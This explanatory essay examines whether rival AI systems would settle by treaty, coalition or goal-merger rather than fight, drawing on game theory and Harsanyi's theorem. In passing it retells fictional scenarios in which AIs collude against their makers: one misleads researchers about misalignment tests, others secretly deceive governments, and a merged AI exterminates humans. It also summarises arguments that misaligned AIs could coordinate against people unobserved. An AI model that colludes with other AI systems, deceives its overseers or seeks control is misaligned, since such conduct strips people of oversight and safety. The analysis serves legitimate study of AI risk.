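# Bargains and mergers between rival AI systems, and whether humans would get a share

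## The argument that rival AIs would settle with each other and leave humans out

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort their scenarios by how many independent agents end up with power. In the scenario that dominated early discussion, one AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up, and the future then depends on that system's goals. In the other, several powerful AI systems with different makers and goals coexist. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) gives the two scenarios those names and judges the second more probable, citing diminishing returns from extra intelligence, physical limits on scaling up hardware, and the narrow gaps between leading competitors.

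Some people find the prospect of many rival AIs reassuring, because AIs with conflicting goals might keep one another in check and humans might live safely among them. *The Polarity Problem* treats such outcomes as likely to be safer for humanity. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, the book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

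One argument against this hope is that powerful AIs would have little reason to fight each other and good means of striking a bargain, and that humans would have no part in the bargain because they would have little to offer the AIs or threaten them with.

### The terms

In a *multipolar* world, several independent agents hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton may contain many agents with their own goals, and a machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions,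 almost unnoticed. So a world can become a singleton without anybody's goals changing, if its members set up an enforcer that none of them can resist.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent acts to maximise the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose one AI's utility is the number of paperclips. Offered either 50 paperclips for certain or a 60 per cent chance of 100, it gambles, because 0.6 × 100 is 60. Suppose another AI's utility is the square root of the number of paperclips. It takes the certain 50, because √50 is about 7.1 and 0.6 × √100 is 6. Both AIs want more paperclips and differ only in how much risk they accept, which can determine whether an AI fights or settles.

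Rival AIs could cooperate in several ways, and two fictional forecasts give examples of them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a race between an American AI and a Chinese one. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) retells that story with more American companies close to the lead.

- In a *merger*, rivals hand their resources to one agent, new or modified, that pursues an agreed compromise of their goals. In *AI 2027* a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replaces both the American and the Chinese AI and inherits the goals of both.
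- A *treaty* leaves the parties separate but limits or divides what each may do or own. Three AIs in the 2026 scenario divide outer space among themselves, with half for one and a quarter for each of the others.
- A *coalition* is a group of agents that act together towards outsiders, whether or not they have merged. In the 2026 scenario a stolen American AI, Agent-4, and its Chinese host, Deep-1, combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one workforce, so intertwined that neither can easily betray the other. The scenario likens this to a corporate merger. Yet each AI keeps its own goals and later claims its own share of space, so no merger of goals has taken place.
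- *Collusion* is secret cooperation against somebody whom the parties are supposed to serve or to check, and it needs no agreement about who gets what. Chinese researchers in the same scenario ask Deep-1 to help them interpret tests of whether Agent-4 is *misaligned*, that is, whether it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Deep-1 steers them towards doubting the tests.

Collusion may not require communication. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis imagines two criminals who have agreed to say that they were in a café. If they know each other well enough, they will give the police matching accounts of what they ate there, even though they never rehearsed that part. He expects superintelligent AIs to be far better at this kind of coordination.

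### How the idea developed

The claim that AIs would merge goes back at least to July 2008, when Dai (2008) posted *trade or merge?* to a mailing list. The message starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to spend money on bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they bear agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm have different aims from its owners. Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought they could avoid ongoing agency costs by building a third AI to serve a weighted average of their goals. They would need to check it only once, during construction. He concluded that "it may be that any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton". The message does not discuss what would happen to humans.

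Scott Alexander gave the idea its popular name, the *values handshake*, in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story he wrote around 2012 and reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017. In the story, a newly built AI works out that older and stronger AIs almost certainly exist somewhere in the universe. It simulates the oldest of them to negotiate a surrender in advance. The simulated AI replies that it, too, woke up believing that an older one existed. Both therefore have reason to promise mercy before either knows which will turn out to be stronger. They can keep the promise by a values handshake, in which both adopt the average of their two value systems, or by leaving the weaker AI alone with its own star system.

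Alexander developed the handshake in an essay dated 1 April 2018, mostly about trade between possible worlds. The date gave him plausible deniability, according to Issawiki's page on the essay, *The Hour I First Believed*. In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. Both AIs can predict how a war would go, and they agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Instead of fighting, each replaces its own program with that of an agreed successor, which wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

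Alexander thought merging was better than dividing the galaxies by treaty. If some resources suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks, a merged agent can put each resource to its best use, while two separate owners would have to keep trading. A merged agent would also present a united front to any third party that threatened it.

The story and the essay divide the shares differently. In the story, the AIs commit themselves before they know their relative strength, and the younger one expects "complete equality" with every AI that came before it. In the essay, both sides know the odds, which determine their shares. A weak party therefore does well under the story's arrangement but badly under the essay's. Humans facing much stronger AIs would presumably be bargaining under the essay's arrangement, since their weakness would be obvious.

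In 2019, Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* made a more general claim, that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, with merging as the leading example. Dai concluded that AIs able to settle their differences by merging do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans cannot count on such laws for protection, contrary to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal. He also argued that an AI its owners can shut down or alter would make an unsuitable partner for one whose owners cannot, so if the ability to merge is a competitive advantage, human control puts an AI at a disadvantage.

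Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, included a version of this argument in his list of reasons to expect disaster, and added that humans could not take part in such schemes at all. According to Bayesian Investor's summary, one of his worries is that many equally matched AIs would cooperate closely enough to function as one.

The darker ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, includes a deal much like his handshake. Two governments believe they have negotiated a peace, but the real compromise is between two misaligned AIs. The 2026 scenario adds an AI that does serve humans and negotiates a share for them.

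### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Conflict between powerful AIs is costly. War uses up resources that both sides want, even the stronger side may lose, and a victory may leave the winner too weak to face another rival.
2. AIs can make binding deals. By examining each other's programs, or by building a common successor, they can rule out cheating in ways not open to human states and firms.
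3. Shares follow power. What a party gets from a deal depends on what it could win, or spoil, without one.
4. Humans have little power compared with such AIs.
5. So humans get little or nothing from the deal.
6. The many-sided world meanwhile turns into one agent or one bloc, and whatever safety humans had hoped to gain from the AIs' rivalry goes with it.

Lines 5 and 6 are separate conclusions that rest on different premises. If conflict wastes resources and deals are binding, the rivalry ends, whatever happens to humans. The conclusion that humans get nothing also requires the claims about power and an often unstated assumption that no strong party to the deal cares about humans for their own sake. An AI that did care would give them part of its own share, however weak they were.

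Each of these steps has critics. A commenter on Alexander's Slate Star Codex story, aphyer, doubted that AIs would always make peace to avoid the losses of conflict. The commenter argued that an AI whose utility is proportional to its number of paperclips would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of getting the whole universe to the certainty of getting half.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the 2025 scenario, disputes that the two AIs would make this deal. It argues that a model's values are fused with its entire architecture, so AIs might not be able to extract them and build them into a successor in any reasonable time. The two AIs might then prefer to fight, or to sign what the critique calls a probabilistic elimination contract, a kind of Russian roulette.

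Luke Perrin, another commenter on the story, argued that a side's share would depend on how much it could destroy, even if it could not win. He expected a roughly even split if attack were so easy that the weaker side could wreck 99 per cent of the stronger side's star systems. If the weaker side could wreck only its own systems, its position would be much worse, though the stronger side would still want those systems intact.

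Humans may have more power than the argument assumes. AI Futures Project imagines a negotiation in which the United States and its loyal AI are the stronger side and would probably win an all-out war. They still get only a quarter of space, because they cannot bear the deaths a war would bring and will not risk losing everything. That outcome also casts doubt on the premise that shares follow power. If AIs gradually get better at coordinating, people may also see power concentrating while they still have enough of it to respond.

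Hanson disagrees that humans would end up with next to nothing. He expects that they could live comfortably on their property if the AIs kept to a shared set of laws. Dai himself saw a possible obstacle to the AIs becoming a single agent. Minds that cannot merge might still rewrite themselves to share a goal, but they would need a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so, and there would be no third party once only two blocs remained.

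### Exclusion, a smaller share, and extinction

Being "left out" can mean that humans have no say in the bargain, that they receive less than they might have had, or that they die. Each of these can happen without the next.

Humans could have no say in a settlement and still lose nothing by it. An infant heir takes no part in settling an estate but may still inherit in full if a trustee acts for the child. An AI that wanted what humans want could act for them in the same way. Even without such a trustee, a deal made for other reasons may give outsiders some protection. In Alexander's story, the elder AI owes its existence to a biological civilisation, so it demands that the younger one spare every such civilisation that might someday build an AI. The younger AI at first refuses, arguing that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage", and agrees only when threatened.

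Conversely, people can have a say in a bargain and still lose a share of what it divides. In the 2026 scenario the American AI reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which accepts the terms. Humanity keeps the Earth and goes on to settle the galaxies, but three quarters of space is permanently closed to it. In the same deal, the other two AIs deceive the governments that had relied on them, telling them about a public arms-control treaty but not about the division of space. The Chinese leadership and other authoritarian regimes learn too late that their AIs have betrayed them.

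Even if a bargain between AIs leads to human extinction, the extinction may come well after the bargain. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the merged AI takes over in 2029, and for a time people live in luxury on a generous basic income, with no real control over anything. In mid-2030 it kills them with biological weapons because they occupy land it wants for more factories and solar panels. The merger had removed the last rival that might have interfered, but it was not the motive for the killing. So someone who accepts every premise of the argument still needs a further reason to expect extinction, namely that the merged agent, or the bloc, would gain more by removing humans than by leaving them where they are.

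## Why rivals would rather settle than fight

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want the same 100 units of resources. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. A wins with probability 0.6, so A can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any peaceful split of the 100 units that gives A more than 48 but less than 68 leaves both better off than war. A 60–40 split and an even split both meet this condition, though the two AIs will disagree about which to choose.

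Political scientists call this interval the *bargaining range*. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that it exists under general conditions. If p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side as fractions of the prize, then both sides prefer peace when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. In the example, p is 0.6, c_A is 0.12 and c_B is 0.08, so the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68. Its width is the total cost of the war and does not depend on who is stronger. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.88, the range would move up to 0.76–0.96 but would still be 0.20 wide.

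This result holds even if both sides are indifferent to risk, as long as neither likes gambling for its own sake. The commenter aphyer's paperclip AI is indifferent to risk, so its preference for a near-even gamble over a certain half makes sense only if war destroys almost nothing. If fighting destroyed 1 per cent of the universe, the gamble would be worth about 49.5 per cent of it, and the AI should take the half.

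An AI that likes risk is harder to satisfy with a fixed share. Suppose each AI's utility is the square of the number of units it gets. War is then worth as much to A as a guaranteed 62 units, and as much to B as a guaranteed 51, so no division of 100 units satisfies both. But Powell pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that such parties can still agree to a lottery with the same odds as the war. If A gets all 100 units with probability 0.6 and B gets them otherwise, each has the same chance of winning as in the war, and the prize is 20 units bigger.

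Some preferences would rule out even that. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) studies conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities as broad as a human's. One part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, discusses AIs that value harm to a rival, or that would rather punish a rival forever than accept less than they demanded. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI's preferences would be so extreme that it lost nothing by going to war. Milder spite is more plausible, because training can favour it by rewarding an AI for beating its opponents rather than for how well it does in absolute terms. A spiteful AI loses less from war, which narrows the bargaining range.

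Fearon asked why rational states ever fight if a better deal is always available. He found three possible answers. The two sides may have private information and reasons to bluff about it. They may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

### Bluffing, and whether better prediction would end it

If A and B each believe they have a 0.7 probability of winning, each expects 56 units from war and will accept no less. Their demands add up to 112 units, more than the 100 available, so they fight. If each instead put its chances at 0.6, they could still settle, because each would want at least 48 units and 4 would be left over.

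Fearon followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds. If they disagree, either one knows something the other does not, or at least one has reasoned badly. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not use this knowledge to get a better offer from Russia, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe their claims, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

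Rivals can also fight when they agree on the odds. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide 100 units, without knowing how much B would lose in a war. There is an 80 per cent chance that B is vulnerable and expects 32 units from fighting, and a 20 per cent chance that it has well-protected backups and expects 38. If A asks for 62 units, both kinds of B accept. If A asks for 68, the vulnerable kind accepts and the protected kind fights. A expects 48 units from fighting, so asking for 68 gives it an average of 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64 units. A therefore does better by asking for 68, despite the 20 per cent risk of war.

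Asking B which kind it is would not help, since either kind would claim to be protected. Fearon showed that in this sort of bargaining, statements that carry no burden or risk for the speaker leave the risk of war unchanged. A signal that does carry one, such as mobilising troops, can be more convincing. But it often works by making war more likely, a risk that a bluffing side would be less willing to take.

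A commenter on Dai's 2019 post about AI coordination argued that war happens only if the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, and that AIs may be better than humans at establishing it. Another commenter replied that this is difficult partly because people try to deceive each other, and that the ability to see through deception might not grow faster than the ability to deceive. In the same discussion, Dai expected superintelligent AIs to be very good at cheating humans, but saw no reason why they would cheat one another more successfully than humans cheat each other, since their ability to detect cheating would improve too.

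If Dai is right that the two abilities keep pace, AIs would be no worse off than human states, but they would still have secrets and reasons to lie about them. Better prediction would remove the disagreements that come from bad reasoning, and there may be many of these. Fearon suspected that limited reasoning was a more important cause of misjudged military strength than secrets were. If secrets were often the cause, leaders would have lowered their estimate of their own chances whenever an opponent refused to back down, and he knew of no clear case in which they had. But an AI cannot deduce that its rival has a weapon if the rival has hidden it well enough.

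The stronger reason for optimism is that AIs might be able to prove what they say. Clifton suggests that two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. An AI could then demonstrate its strength without revealing the military technology behind it. It could also disclose information only if the other side makes a binding promise not to exploit it. According to Clifton, if AIs can do both, a settlement without waste is always possible, although they might still fail to reach it.

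This may be too expensive for very complex AIs. Clifton notes that the only way to learn how willing such an AI is to fight might be to run costly simulations of it in many situations. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that a war involving AIs would be fought with new kinds of weapons. The paper is about war between AIs and humans, but both problems remain when both sides are AIs.

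Even perfect information would not prevent every war. Powell observes that after a few years of a long civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet they keep fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after growing more certain about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. In cases like these, better prediction might only make the war start sooner.

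### Deals that nobody enforces

Fearon took indivisible prizes less seriously than his other two explanations. Parties can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on another issue, and as a last resort they can draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. AIs competing for energy, computing hardware or galaxies would find it even easier to reach a split, because all of these can be divided into small shares.

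Powell argued that the indivisibility of a prize is not a separate cause of war. Both sides would prefer a lottery for the prize to a war with the same odds, so if they fight anyway, it must be because they do not trust the loser to accept the lottery's result.

Dai worked through an example of this in the discussion of his 2019 post. Two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could each save that money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with nine of the ten faces giving B to A. But if nothing enforces the result, A can attack after losing the roll. B would then lose its independence with probability 0.9 on the roll and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in a war after winning the roll, for a total of 0.99. B would have a better chance of staying independent if it fought instead of rolling, because its chance would be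 0.1 rather than 0.01.

B's chance of defeat is 0.99 only if B surrenders when it loses the roll but A fights when it loses. If B also broke the agreement, the roll would not prevent a fight, and B's chance of defeat would return to 0.9. Paying B to surrender does not work either because, as Dai pointed out, A could take the payment back once it had taken over B.

So to keep the peace, the two sides need a way to bind themselves as well as common knowledge of the odds. Dai expects AIs to have one, either by inspecting each other or by jointly building a successor. If either works, A can no longer attack after an unlucky roll. Of Fearon's three explanations for war, the inability to commit is the one AIs have the best prospect of overcoming, provided they acquire the means before they need them.

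### Rapid shifts of power and surprise attacks

Rivals may most need a way to make binding promises when their power is changing quickly. Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year, and a war would permanently reduce that total by a fifth. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.9 from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 units a year. If it waits, A will be able to insist on at least 0.9 × 80 = 72 units a year, leaving B with at most 28. A could offer B all 100 units this year to avoid war, but over any period longer than 18 years B would still do better by fighting. A would be willing to promise B more than 28 units a year, but next year it would gain by breaking that promise.

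B attacks in this example even though it knows the exact odds and does not expect A ever to attack. Fearon stressed that a declining power may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In Powell's version of the model, which the example follows, a patient party prefers war if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. If d is 0.2, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

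The same threshold applies to the advantage of striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B does, a gap of 30 points. A then needs at least 0.75 × 80 = 60 units to accept peace, and B needs 0.55 × 80 = 44. No division of 100 units gives them both enough, so at least one will always be tempted to attack. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot build trust through repeated dealings, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

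Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage had often caused a war by itself. He found that even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack no matter what they agreed to. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing and uncertainty more dangerous.

Power could shift much faster between AIs than it has between states. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow in sudden jumps, and perhaps exponentially if AIs improve themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing to build advanced AI, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. A rising AI could reassure its rival by limiting its own growth or sharing the sources of its new strength, much as European powers sometimes let rivals make compensating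 territorial gains. But it would have to do so in a way it could not secretly reverse.

Clifton gives two reasons why AIs might not manage this in time. They may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival's mind or design a trustworthy successor. Or they may know how to build more transparent successors but put it off because the work is slow and a competitor could pull ahead in the meantime. So the case for peace is weaker for the first AIs that can wage war than for the mature superintelligences Dai and Alexander had in mind.

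### Two costs of better commitment and of armed peace

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause wars. Suppose A irrevocably commits to rejecting anything under 65 units, and B, without knowing this, commits to rejecting anything under 40. Each demand falls within the bargaining range, but together they come to 105 units, and the two AIs fight a war that neither wanted. Clifton considers this a separate cause of conflict, which AIs cannot remove just by becoming more credible or more open, since they may have to commit before they know what others have done. Small improvements in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging AIs to issue threats. To reduce the danger, AIs could agree on a fallback procedure for commitments that clash, but they would have to do so beforehand.

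Keeping the peace may be expensive too, because rivals have to keep enough weapons to deter each other. The examples so far have left out this expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might itself drive the United States to war. Powell, who cites Eisenhower's letter, points out that a state may prefer to fight once if deterrence costs more in the long run. If A and B each had to spend 12 of the 100 units on defence every year, they would have 76 left to share. The winner of a war would keep 80 a year, because it would have no rival to guard against. No division of 76 units can give A its 48 and B its 32. To make peace worthwhile, the AIs would have to disarm as well as agree on shares. A merger would achieve both by leaving no separate rival to deter.

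## Merging goals into a joint utility function

Before A and B could merge, they would have to agree on the merged agent's goals. The usual proposal is a *joint utility function*, a weighted sum of the two original ones. If A's goal is paperclips, B's is thumbtacks, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent scores each outcome at 0.6 × A's utility + 0.4 × B's utility and chooses the actions with the highest expected score. The weights would presumably depend on each side's bargaining power.

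### From two AIs to one

Dai's proposal came from his comparison with companies. A merged company has to supervise its managers and employees for as long as it exists, but a new AI whose only aim was to maximise the joint utility function would not need supervision.

A and B would each watch the new AI being built, because Dai thought it much easier to confirm what a new AI will maximise than to prove what program an existing one is running. They would then give it all their information and physical assets. The handover has to be complete, because if A kept even a tenth of its factories, it would still be a separate party with its old goal, which the new AI would have to bargain with or guard against.

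The same reasoning applies to whatever agents remain. Suppose A and B have merged with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the merged agent then merges with C on equal terms. The new agent maximises 0.3 × A's utility + 0.2 × B's + 0.5 × C's, which is another weighted sum, so it can merge again. Enough of these mergers would produce the singleton that Dai predicted, which would serve a weighted average of all the original goals.

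Repeated mergers would produce a singleton that serves everyone who was there at the start only if both sides gain from every merger. The last few mergers are the most doubtful, because a large bloc might lose less by seizing a small AI's resources than by giving its goal any weight. In that case the world would still end up with a singleton, but it would not serve everyone who was there at the start.

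### Harsanyi's theorem

A and B could combine their utilities in other ways, such as multiplying them or having the merged agent prioritize whichever side is worse off. The standard argument for a weighted sum is a theorem from John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi was asking how an impartial observer should judge what is good for a society, but his reasoning, which rests on three premises, covers any agent that acts for several parties.

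- Each party's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which means that the party ranks gambles by their average utility.
- The merged agent's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the merged agent. Economists call this condition *Pareto indifference*.

In Mongin's (1994) notation, these premises imply that the merged agent's utility must be u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b, where u₁, u₂ and so on are the parties' utilities. The constant b does not affect any choice. Guaranteeing that the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are positive requires a stronger third premise, under which the merged agent must also prefer a gamble that is better for one party and no worse for any other.

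Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for AIs. Let each AI's utility run from 0, its worst outcome, to 1, its best, and let the merged agent assign 0 to the outcome that is worst for both. Take an outcome that gives A 0.5 and B 0.8, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

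- Heads gives A 0.5 and B 0.8. Tails gives both of them 0.
- Heads gives A 0.5 and B 0. Tails gives A 0 and B 0.8.

In both gambles, A has a 50% chance of getting a utility of 0.5, and B has a 50% chance of getting 0.8. A and B are each indifferent between the gambles, so the merged agent must be too. The value it assigns to the outcome (0.5, 0.8) must therefore equal the sum of the values it assigns to (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.8).

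For A, (0.5, 0) is as good as an even chance of 1, and B gets 0 either way, so the merged agent must value (0.5, 0) half as much as (1, 0). The value it assigns to (1, 0) is A's weight, so (0.5, 0) is worth 0.5 times A's weight. By the same reasoning, (0, 0.8) is worth 0.8 times B's weight. The original outcome is therefore worth 0.5 × A's weight + 0.8 × B's weight.

An AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to mind what happens to its partner. It therefore has no reason to share the objection that someone who cares about equality might raise, which is that the second gamble always leaves one side with nothing while the first treats both alike.

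Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives another, self-contained proof. Real AIs would probably satisfy the premises only roughly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion holds approximately when the premises nearly hold.

A and B have good reason to accept the Pareto condition. If the merged agent would choose an option that both liked less than another, they could both gain by designing it differently. It is less obvious why they should want the merged agent to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They care about what they will get from it, and an agent that violates the axioms might give them more.

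### Weights and scales

The weights in a joint utility function mean nothing until the parties have fixed the scale of each utility function. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if a function u describes an agent's preferences, 100u and 0.01u describe them equally well, because the agent would make the same choices with any of the three. But rescaling one of two functions can change which option maximizes their sum. If A's utility runs from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 100, a merged agent that gives both functions equal weight cares a hundred times as much about moving B from its worst outcome to its best as about doing the same for A.

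One way to put agents' utilities on a common scale is to set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Oesterheld describes two equally powerful agents who would disagree about whether this was fair. The first cares almost entirely about a state of the world that is very rarely attainable. The second divides all states into good and bad, and can usually make a good one more likely. In an ordinary decision, the merged agent might be able to raise the first agent's utility by 0.01 or the second's by 0.2. It would nearly always help the second, so the first would have little reason to join. Oesterheld also considers a millionaire and a beggar who merge with equal weight on each one's utility, which means the millionaire gives up half of a fortune and gets almost nothing in return.

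Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that the original version allowed some people to count for more than others, and that a moral philosopher who wants equality has to assume it separately. AIs negotiating a merger would have no reason to make that assumption.

### A weight is not a share

Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs agreed on a successor that would want the two goods in a 60–40 mix. Weighting their utility functions 0.6 and 0.4 would not necessarily produce that mix, because the result depends on how much each side values additional resources.

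Let x be the fraction of all resources that goes to A. If each AI's utility equals the fraction it receives, the merged agent maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which equals 0.4 + 0.2x. This rises with x, so A gets everything and B gets nothing. However much A already has, the next unit is worth 0.6 if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B.

If utility is the logarithm of the fraction, each additional unit is worth less to a party that already has a lot. The merged agent then shifts resources towards A until 0.6/x equals 0.4/(1 − x), where A's share, x, is 0.6. If utility is the square root of the fraction, the agent stops when 0.6/√x equals 0.4/√(1 − x), and A's share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent.

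The table also gives the result for a party with a weight of only 0.05, which humans might have alongside a powerful AI. Every row has two parties with the same kind of utility function, and the other party holds the remaining weight.

| Utility from a fraction x of resources | Share with a weight of 0.6 | Share with a weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 0% |
| √x | 69% | 0.3% |
| ln x | 60% | 5% |

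A small weight may be worth nothing, but it may be worth a great deal to a party that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the merged agent gives humans' utility a weight of 0.05 and the AI's a weight of 0.95. Humans want 1 per cent of all resources and have no use for more, so their utility is 1 if they get that much and 0 if they do not. The AI's utility is the fraction it receives. Giving humans their 1 per cent then adds 0.05 to the merged agent's score and subtracts only 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so they get all they want. This depends on humans having been given the 0.05 weight when the goals were merged.

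If A and B both have square-root utility, they can calculate the weights that produce the division they want. A 60–40 split requires a weight of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. When utility is proportional to resources, no weights will reliably produce that split, because whichever agent has a weight above one half gets everything. At exactly one half, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny difference in the resources needed to make paperclips and thumbtacks would determine the division.

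The all-or-nothing result depends on the resources being interchangeable. Suppose instead there are 100 units of matter. Each unit in the first half can make three paperclips or two thumbtacks, and each unit in the second half can make two paperclips or three thumbtacks. A merged agent with equal weights puts each half to its better use and makes 150 of each product. If A and B had split both halves evenly and worked separately, they would have made 125 of each. Here the weighted sum does what Alexander hoped a merger would. But if A's weight rises above 0.6, the merged agent turns the second half into paperclips as well.

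### When both sides want a lottery

AIs whose utility is proportional to resources could avoid the problem by drawing lots to decide which successor to build. A 60 per cent chance of a successor that makes only paperclips is worth as much to A as getting 60 per cent of the resources for certain. The AIs could also divide the resources instead of merging, but Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave an example in which division would not help.

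Suppose one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half of the universe each.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI plan to build a merged agent that weights their goals equally, and that this agent could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.95 or the staple target with probability 0.94. It would always make paperclips. The staple AI foresees this and refuses to merge. If they raise the staple AI's weight enough to change the decision, the paperclip AI refuses.

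Both AIs might accept a coin toss, which would give the paperclip AI a 0.475 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.47 chance. But the merged agent would have no reason to toss the coin. It would value the toss at 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94, and making paperclips at 0.95. An agent that maximises expected utility never values a lottery more than its best prize.

Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may be willing to merge only into an AI that is not rational by that definition. He suggested that AIs might therefore not follow standard decision theory, which seems to have been designed for individuals rather than groups.

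A simpler solution is to toss the coin before building anything. If it lands heads, A and B build an ordinary paperclip maximiser, and if it lands tails, an ordinary staple maximiser. Neither successor has to value a lottery for its own sake. But the loser of the toss then has a strong incentive to back out, as country A did after losing the die roll in Dai's later example. The two AIs would therefore have to give up control of their assets before the toss, perhaps to a simple machine that tosses the coin and builds whichever successor wins.

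Alternatively, they could build an agent that does prefer the lottery to either of its prizes. This agent would violate the *independence* axiom, under which mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles does not change which of them is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention rejecting this axiom as one of the known objections to Harsanyi's argument. The agent could treat fairness between its two makers as a goal, but it would need to remember that it had already tossed the coin. Otherwise, once the coin had landed on paperclips, it would prefer another toss to the certainty of making paperclips, and would toss again.

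### When the parties hold different beliefs

In his first message, Dai proposed that the merged agent average its makers' beliefs as well as their utilities. In his second, he described a case where both makers would reject such an agent.

Suppose two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which either AI could spend on something else worth 2 units of utility. The contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own guess, which is more than 2, so each tries. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of only 0.45. It would expect 1.35 units from an attempt, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs know this beforehand, so Dai expects them to refuse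 to merge.

One could defend the merged agent by pointing out that at most one of the guesses can be right, so two attempts would together cost 4 and gain no more than 3. But each AI judges the merger by its own beliefs, and each is confident that the other would be the one wasting money.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what kind of agent such parties should build. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

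A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot give both Alice and Bob 27. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Alice all of it if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob all of it if her weight is below one third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the parties assign the same probabilities to events.

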